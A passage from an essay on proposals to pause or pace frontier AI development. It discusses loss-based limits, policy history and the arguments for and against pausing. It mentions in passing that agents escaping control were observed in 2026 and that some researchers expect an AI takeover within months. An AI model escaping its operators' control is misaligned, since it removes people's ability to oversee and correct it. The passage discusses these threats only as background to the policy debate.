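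and perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. If a model gave three words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it also reflects gains from more efficient training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who preferred it for this reason but was not sure it was the right basis for a limit. Publishing the scores also had a downside for OpenAI, because competitors could see where it stood.

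Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, who had helped to discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, thought loss was an excellent research tool but a poor limit by itself. Loss describes a model after pretraining and does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. It would also be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

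The objection is sound. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, spend the saved money on reinforcement learning, and produce a far more capable agent with the same official score. A limit also gives companies a reason to score badly, when they normally want to look as good as possible. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but outsiders cannot check them without access to the company.

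### What brought the idea back

Kingdon's three streams help to explain the timing. In the problem stream, ChatGPT made AI's progress obvious to the public. Specialists were less surprised, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models early in 2022. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% were the following August. ChatGPT explains the sudden interest of 2023 far more than any new argument about superintelligence does.

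Policy specialists had spent years working on chips but had developed few proposals for pauses. So Biden's 2023 executive order included reporting thresholds, while the call for a six-month halt did not lead to one. By 2026, politicians could choose among a draft treaty, waiting periods and several methods for inspecting AI labs.

The politics stream has changed direction more than once. Public concern was still at about 50% in 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned Biden's approach, so voters' concern was not enough to keep rules in place. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government also agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, expects much of AI policy to emerge from successive emergencies. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he mentions "Black October",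 when AI systems found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure.

New participants made these proposals harder to dismiss. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Neither he nor Bengio owed his reputation to the early AI risk circle, and nobody could plausibly call either of them a Luddite. The organisers were more familiar, as Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger since the 1990s.

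New evidence mattered most in 2026. Automated research and escaping agents, which nobody had observed in 2001 or even in 2023, persuaded some people who had good reason to resist the conclusion. Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

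Companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest, because one that covers everyone protects whoever is already ahead. In the models of races between countries, a leader should accept a mutual pause more readily than a follower. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. But he also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) notes both positions with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either.

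### The case against pausing

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely and that it will bring enormous benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause would mean many more such deaths. But halting new training would cause a smaller loss than giving up AI altogether, because people could still use existing models, which can already do a good deal of medical research.

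Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers learn by testing current systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause on building stronger systems would push them back to theory, which had worked poorly for MIRI. She also expected chips and algorithms to improve during a pause, so that companies would advance rapidly when it ended. A treaty could prevent this by also limiting chip production and research, but broader limits would require more powerful enforcers. Shengjia Zhao, who supported the employees' statement, warned that a poorly executed slowdown could make things worse.

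China remains the hardest objection to slowing AI development. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless export controls widen that lead, even his moderate plan needs China to slow down too. Lifland thinks safety will take many more years, which makes an agreement even more necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have American companies start again only if China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.
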